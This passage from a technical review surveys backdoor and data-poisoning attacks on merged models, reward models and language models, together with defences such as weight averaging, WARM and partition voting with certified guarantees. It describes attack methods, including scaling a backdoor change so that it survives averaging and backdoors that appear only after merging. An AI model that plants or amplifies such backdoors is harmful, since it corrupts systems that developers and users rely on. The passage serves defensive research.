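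They strengthened both attacks by subtracting each of several clean models from the poisoned one, which gave several estimates of the backdoor vector. They kept only the weights for which all the estimates had the same sign, and added the estimates together. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen weights helped far less, so the gain didn't come just from making the change larger.

An attacker can still make the backdoor change larger, because a plain average doesn't limit how much one model can contribute, whereas in a vote each model counts only once. If the attacker expects ten models to be averaged, it can multiply the change by ten before publishing its model, and the average will contain the backdoor at its original strength. Stronger backdoor vectors barely affected clean accuracy in the experiments of Pawlak and colleagues, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal a moderate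 increase.

Merging models that do different tasks creates another difficulty. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged two backdoored and four clean image models, each trained for its own task. Even with the most accurate merging method they tried, attack success stayed above 70% on the two affected tasks, and the backdoors also spread to tasks whose own models were clean. This may be because only one model is trained for each task, so a method that preserves skills found in a single model will tend to preserve backdoors found in a single model too. Some methods also multiply each model's weight change by a fixed 0.3, which for six models is almost twice the 1/6 used in a plain average.

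Defences against these stronger attacks have had mixed results:

- Yang and colleagues look for weights that react strongly to artificial triggers and reset them to their values in the base model. This lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and cost about 1% in accuracy.
- Pawlak and colleagues create a backdoor of their own, triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector from the merged model. Backdoor vectors resemble one another enough for this to reduce BadMerging's success on ImageNet-100 from 84.0% to 66.8%, but the strengthened version still succeeded 99.8% of the time.
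- Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, train a backdoored image model further on 2,000 triggered examples, which shows the direction of the backdoor in weight space, and then move the weights the opposite way. This removed about 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average, but the defender has to know the trigger or reconstruct it.

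The last of these doesn't require a population at all.

Later attacks target language models. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) plants a backdoor that survives merging and is activated by particular words in the input. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes the success rates of this attack and BadMerging as high, but notes that their triggers leave recognisable marks that defences can search for. *RogueMerge* (2026) reports testing backdoors and three other kinds of attack on more than 170 merged language models, across six merging methods.

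Merging can even create a backdoor. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which several specialised models seem harmless on their own and the backdoor appears only once someone merges them. The attacker must control all of these models, which is less realistic than publishing one bad model and waiting for others to use it. Still, because such an attack is possible, the merged model needs testing as well as each separate model.

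### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Weight averaging may also help with accidental errors. Ramé and colleagues studied this in reward models. Their method, WARM, fine-tunes several models on the same preference data, each with a different example order and slightly different training settings, then averages their weights.

One experiment swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs. This is a lot of noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that randomly swapping the answers in 16% of pairs for one reward model, and 33% for another, halved the average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers.

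Ramé and colleagues compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores (ensembling). The weight-averaged model agreed with clearly fewer of the swapped labels, so it had memorised fewer errors. It did slightly worse on the correct training labels but better on summaries from unfamiliar models. That last gain was small. In the pair of models they show in detail, accuracy stayed between about 71% and 72%.

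The benefits were larger when the reward model was used to select summaries or train a language model. When picking the best of many summaries, an average of six reward models trained on the corrupted data beat the best single model and an ensemble of two. With clean data, a language model trained by reinforcement learning on WARM's scores won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

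They explain the difference between the two kinds of averaging with a simplified network that has two layers. The first layer detects features of the input, and the second decides how much each feature counts. Suppose that a training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. In a run that learns the feature, both layers use it, and in a run that doesn't, neither does. An ensemble averages the finished scores, so the feature gets a weight of pⱼ. Weight averaging averages each layer separately. The feature then has strength pⱼ in the first layer and pⱼ again in the second, and the layers multiply to give

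pⱼ²

A useful feature that 90% of runs learn has a weight of 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the weight average. A feature that helps to memorise a few wrong labels, and that only 10% of runs learn, has a weight of 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the weight average. Weight averaging thus favours features that the runs have in common. In a network with L layers, a feature learned by a fraction pⱼ of the runs would have a weight of pⱼ to the power L in the weight average.

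The squaring may not apply fully to backdoors. Li and colleagues also analysed two-layer networks and found that the part of a backdoor that depends on changes in both layers is usually much smaller than the parts that depend on a change in only one. If so, averaging ten models, one of which has a backdoor, leaves roughly a tenth of the backdoor's effect on the score, rather than the hundredth that squaring would give.

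### When every model has learned the same poison

Dilution works only if most members lack the backdoor. If m of k models share the same backdoor change, B, the average contains

(m/k) · B

Two poisoned models out of six are then no better than one out of three, and if all six are poisoned, the backdoor stays at full strength. The formula for reward models gives the same result, because a feature that every run learns has p = 1, so p² is also 1.

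Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested how averaging models' weights affects the shortcuts they have learned. They fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2 after adding special tokens to some reviews and making the labels follow simple rules about these tokens, such as which of two tokens came first. Such a shortcut resembles a backdoor, since a token with no meaning determines the answer. Each model learned one shortcut that both models shared and one of its own. Averaging preserved the shared shortcut with only a small drop in accuracy on it, while the separate shortcuts were mostly lost.

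They also averaged six models that each had a different shortcut. The averaged model kept almost none of the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models did. A single model trained on all six datasets together kept more of the shortcuts, so much of the benefit came from training on the datasets separately.

The results for language-model backdoors agree. Li and colleagues merged several poisoned models, some of which had identical backdoors, and found that averaging them protected about as well as averaging fewer models would. Switching components protected better, though it is more limited if every available version of a component carries the backdoor.

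WARM gave no such protection in a later test by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" when a prompt contained the words "can you". Judges then compared its answers on quality alone. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Reward models trained on these pairs learned to favour the word. When they used WARM to train the language model further, the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose to 100%. The share rose more slowly with two other methods meant to make reward models more robust, peaking at 59% and 67%, but those methods also improved the answers much less.

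Nobody had falsified a label in that experiment, so it resembles a clean-label attack more than random error. As in the experiment with swapped labels, all the reward models learned from the same data. Each run memorised random errors in its own way, and averaging removed some of them. The link between quality and the word "AI" was consistent, so every run could learn it. Sharing data is therefore less of a problem for scattered mistakes than for planted examples that all reinforce the same pattern.

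Training ten models on the same dataset with different random seeds and averaging them is unlikely to remove a backdoor. Averaging models from ten different organisations may not help either if they all used the same poisoned public dataset. If a developer splits one dataset into ten parts and trains a model on each, each planted example reaches only one model, but an attacker who planted 200 examples would still have about 20 in each part. Even ten planted examples had a substantial effect in the AutoBackdoor experiments, so all the models might learn the backdoor to some extent, and averaging them would preserve it.

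## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

Each model gets one vote, no matter how far its weights have moved. If the models are also trained on separate parts of the data, the vote count gives a guarantee against poisoning, including targeted poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved this in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for a method usually called DPA.

1. Pass each training example through a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the example into a number, and use that number to assign it to one of k parts.
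2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random seeds so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If a developer cut the dataset into consecutive blocks instead, one example inserted at the start would shift other examples across every block boundary and could change all k models.

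### From a vote margin to a guarantee

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the leader stays ahead after r such changes as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2r

Every other answer starts with no more votes than the runner-up, so the same limit covers it.

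Suppose 38 of 50 models call a hostile restaurant review negative and 12 call it positive. After 12 changes to the training data, the count is at worst 26 to 24, and the answer is still "negative". A thirteenth change could produce a 25 to 25 tie, so the guarantee covers 13 changes if ties go to "negative" and 12 otherwise. Editing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the hash may send the new version to a different part. Changing only a label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels.

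The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the vote of every model that a bad example reaches, so it covers clean-label attacks and backdoors as well as random errors. For a backdoor, the developer counts the votes on an input that contains the trigger. The guarantee also applies to data that are already poisoned. If the vote is 38 to 12 and the training set contains up to 12 planted examples, training without them would have given the same answer. The guarantee holds with certainty, unlike the probability bounds for BBoxER and differentially private training.

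The guarantee depends on keeping the data separate. If each example is used to train d models, one bad example can change the margin by 2d. Levine and Feizi point out that classical ensembles often train each model on a random half of the data, so each example affects about half the models. With 50 models, one bad example could change the margin by about 50, far more than the 26 in the example. A vote among 30 noisy copies from evolution strategies (ES) offers even less protection, because all 30 depend on the same training data. But a developer could train each of the 50 models with ES on its own part of the data and keep the guarantee, since the proof applies to any training method that gives repeatable results.

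Each training example must affect only the model trained on its part of the data. Levine and Feizi corrected inherited code that broke this rule. It used the whole dataset to calculate the normalisation constants for rescaling images, which would have let one example slightly affect every model. In fine-tuning, all the models also start from the same base model, so any backdoor already in it reaches every model, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

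### Certified results and lost accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
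|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On digits, with 3,000 parts, each model sees about 20 images and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder, and the guarantee there covers nine changes, only 0.02% of the training set. With k parts, the largest possible guarantee is k/2 changes, which requires a unanimous vote. Using more parts raises this limit but also makes the models weaker, so they agree less often.

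Splitting the data can severely reduce accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million small images in 1,000 categories. A single model trained on all of them was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. With 100 guesses allowed per image, it fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%.

Models that already have useful features lose much less accuracy when trained on a small part of the data. In a version of DPA that defends only against changed labels, Levine and Feizi trained a shared network on all the photographs without their labels. Each of 1,000 small classifiers then learned from the labels of about 50 photographs. The vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it tolerated 392 changed labels. Pretrained language models also need relatively few examples to learn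 a task through fine-tuning, so partition voting may work well for them too.

### Bagging, overlapping parts and run-offs

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, so the samples can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a robustness guarantee for bagging and certified 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 changed examples, counting an edit as one change. DPA counts an edit as two changes, a removal and an addition, so covering 100 edits requires a guarantee against 200 changes. With 1,200 parts, DPA certifies 92.1% of the images against 100 additions or removals and 86.5% against 200. Bagging's guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on estimates from a limited number of random samples.

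Finite aggregation uses overlap in a more controlled way. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, split the data into kd small parts and send each part to d of kd models. One example still reaches 1/k of the models, but some of those models probably vote for the runner-up already, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. Accounting for these models gives a tighter guarantee. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of images certified against ten changes to the training data from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required training 1,600 models instead of 50.

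Two other refinements get stronger guarantees from the same models. In *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), every model votes again between the top two answers, so models that first chose a different answer still affect the result. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions an attacker can change at once. This number is often smaller than guarantees calculated separately for each prediction suggest, because the examples that would change one prediction may not affect another.

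### A limit set by how much data the task needs

Better voting rules can probably improve these guarantees only so far. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than the order of

N/n

poisoned examples in a training set of N. Roughly, if one example in n is poisoned, any n examples drawn at random will contain a poisoned one on average.

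DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit. Divide N examples into N/n parts of n each, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the vote for the top two answers. The guarantee is then about

(p₁ − p₂) · N/(2n)

With 50,000 examples, a task that takes 100 to learn and vote shares of 80% and 20%, that is 150 changes.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simplified tasks, such as pure memorisation and separating bell-shaped clusters of points. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of untargeted attacks, since the same poison may be unable to damage many predictions at once, but this objection doesn't apply to targeted attacks.

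A learner that needs less data therefore makes a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues trained on altered copies of the images and got similar accuracy from smaller parts of the data, which doubled the number of changes DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs.

Larger datasets should also make partition voting more robust. Doubling the data allows twice as many parts of the same size, which about doubles the number of poisoned examples the vote is guaranteed to withstand. Extra clean data do little to protect a single model from a backdoor. Partition voting works less well for rare skills. If only 20 examples teach a model how to handle a certain request, at most 20 of 500 models will be trained on one.

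### Voting on text

Early work on language applied partition voting to classification, where votes are easy to count. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), for example, used the k models to relabel the whole training set. Votes on open-ended answers are harder to count because 50 models may write 50 different sentences that mean the same thing.

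In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) let the models vote on one word fragment at a time. All the models receive the prompt and the text so far, and the winning fragment becomes part of the text. If poisoning can't change the first fragment, it also can't change the text used for the second vote, and so on. The guarantee for an opening of several fragments is therefore the smallest guarantee among them.

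This guarantee is stricter than most users need, since replacing "You should" with "It is best to" would count as a successful attack. Ghitu and Wicker add a second guarantee, which covers only attacks that produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 12 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and none for "Sure". Three bad examples could make "I" win outright. Making "Sure" win outright would take eight, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the other words.

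The experiment used 20 models, each trained with DPO on a separate part of a dataset of human preferences about AI answers. The table gives results for OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The harmful text was the less safe of two answers in the dataset.

| Added or removed preference pairs | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies whose first fragment cannot change | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
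| Average length of the opening that cannot change | 6.1 fragments | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Replies whose first fragment cannot become the harmful one | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average length before the harmful text could continue | 20.8 fragments | 19.3 | 9.2 |

A run-off between the top two fragments raised the 45.5% to 62.0%. But nine changed pairs is a small attack, and with 20 models no simple vote can guarantee robustness to more than ten.

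Choosing a software tool suits voting better, because there are relatively few options. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a small OLMo model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the models choose a different valid call. This guarantee doesn't mean the choice is correct. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to partitioning is unknown.

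The other obstacle is the computation needed to produce answers. Training is manageable, since each model sees only its own part of the data, but every answer requires running all the models. On one graphics processor, a response from the 500 models took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. Wang and Feizi limited the computation for images by making each model narrower, which is hard to do when every model starts from the same pretrained network.

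Voting on phrases of five fragments also reduces the number of rounds when checking for harmful text. Ghitu and Wicker found that later phrases had stronger guarantees than early ones, partly because the models often defaulted to stock refusals. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from these refusals.

### More poison than the margin covers

An attacker who plants 200 examples puts about four in each of 50 parts, and the guarantee for 50 models covers far fewer than 200. If all the models learn the backdoor, they may vote 50 to 0 for the attacker's answer. That answer would have the largest possible guarantee, because removing a few planted examples would not change it.

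Voting can help beyond its guarantee if each model needs several planted examples to learn the backdoor. If each model needs ten, an attacker would need about 500 against 50 models when the hash spreads them evenly, or 260 when the attacker can aim them at 26 parts. Wang and Feizi propose a hash with randomly chosen weights, which makes aiming harder.

They also tested more changes than the guarantee covers, which is at most eight for 16 models. The trigger was a black square in the middle of an image, either 16 pixels or one pixel wide. The table gives attack success rates.

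| Poisoned images | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 models | Single pixel, one model | Single pixel, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

The models learn the large square from a few examples, so dividing the poison among them soon stops helping. The single pixel takes many more examples to learn, and a sixteenth of the poison is rarely enough. But the 16 models also learned much less of the real task, with 18.3% accuracy.

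A test by Ghitu and Wicker has a similar problem. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla. For OLMo-1B, voting among 20 models lowered attack success from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst case. Each part was still about 10% poison, so splitting the data doesn't explain the drop by itself. Each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, the first 100 at a reduced learning rate, while the single model trained for 5,000. The 20 models may have learned less of everything, and Ghitu and Wicker don't report how well they learned the intended preferences.

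### One model per supplier

When a developer buys data from several suppliers, one bad supplier may corrupt thousands of examples, and splitting the data by hash would spread them across every part. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) instead train one model on each supplier's data. These models together write new answers to the training prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model is trained on those answers. Only that final model responds to users, so the system doesn't have to run several models and take a vote for each response.

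The simplest rule for combining the models gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model assigns it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three models give a planted word probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.01, averaging gives 0.31, while this rule gives 0.01 before rescaling. In one test, two models had both learned to end answers with a joke, and each had learned to begin them with a different planted word. The final model kept the joke marker in 94.1% of answers and produced neither planted word in 320 attempts. A stricter method that accepted or rejected whole answers returned no answer to any request.

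Requiring every model to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When one of four suppliers' datasets had no jokes, the combined models never produced the joke marker in 128 answers. When only three of the four had to agree, the marker appeared in 104. Differences in wording also suppressed it. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the marker appeared in only 5 of 128 answers. This rose to 111 after Narang and colleagues counted similar phrases as support for each other.

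A lower threshold also lets more harmful answers through. In another experiment, some of the four models had learned to give bad medical advice. When three models had to agree, the number of bad answers out of 80 was 1 with one such model, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

Narang and colleagues measured these effects but did not prove a robustness certificate. One altered example changes only one of the original models, but that model helps write all the new training answers, so the example's influence on the final model has no simple limit. The method also relies on the suppliers being independent, because an attacker who sells data under three company names could meet an agreement threshold of three alone.
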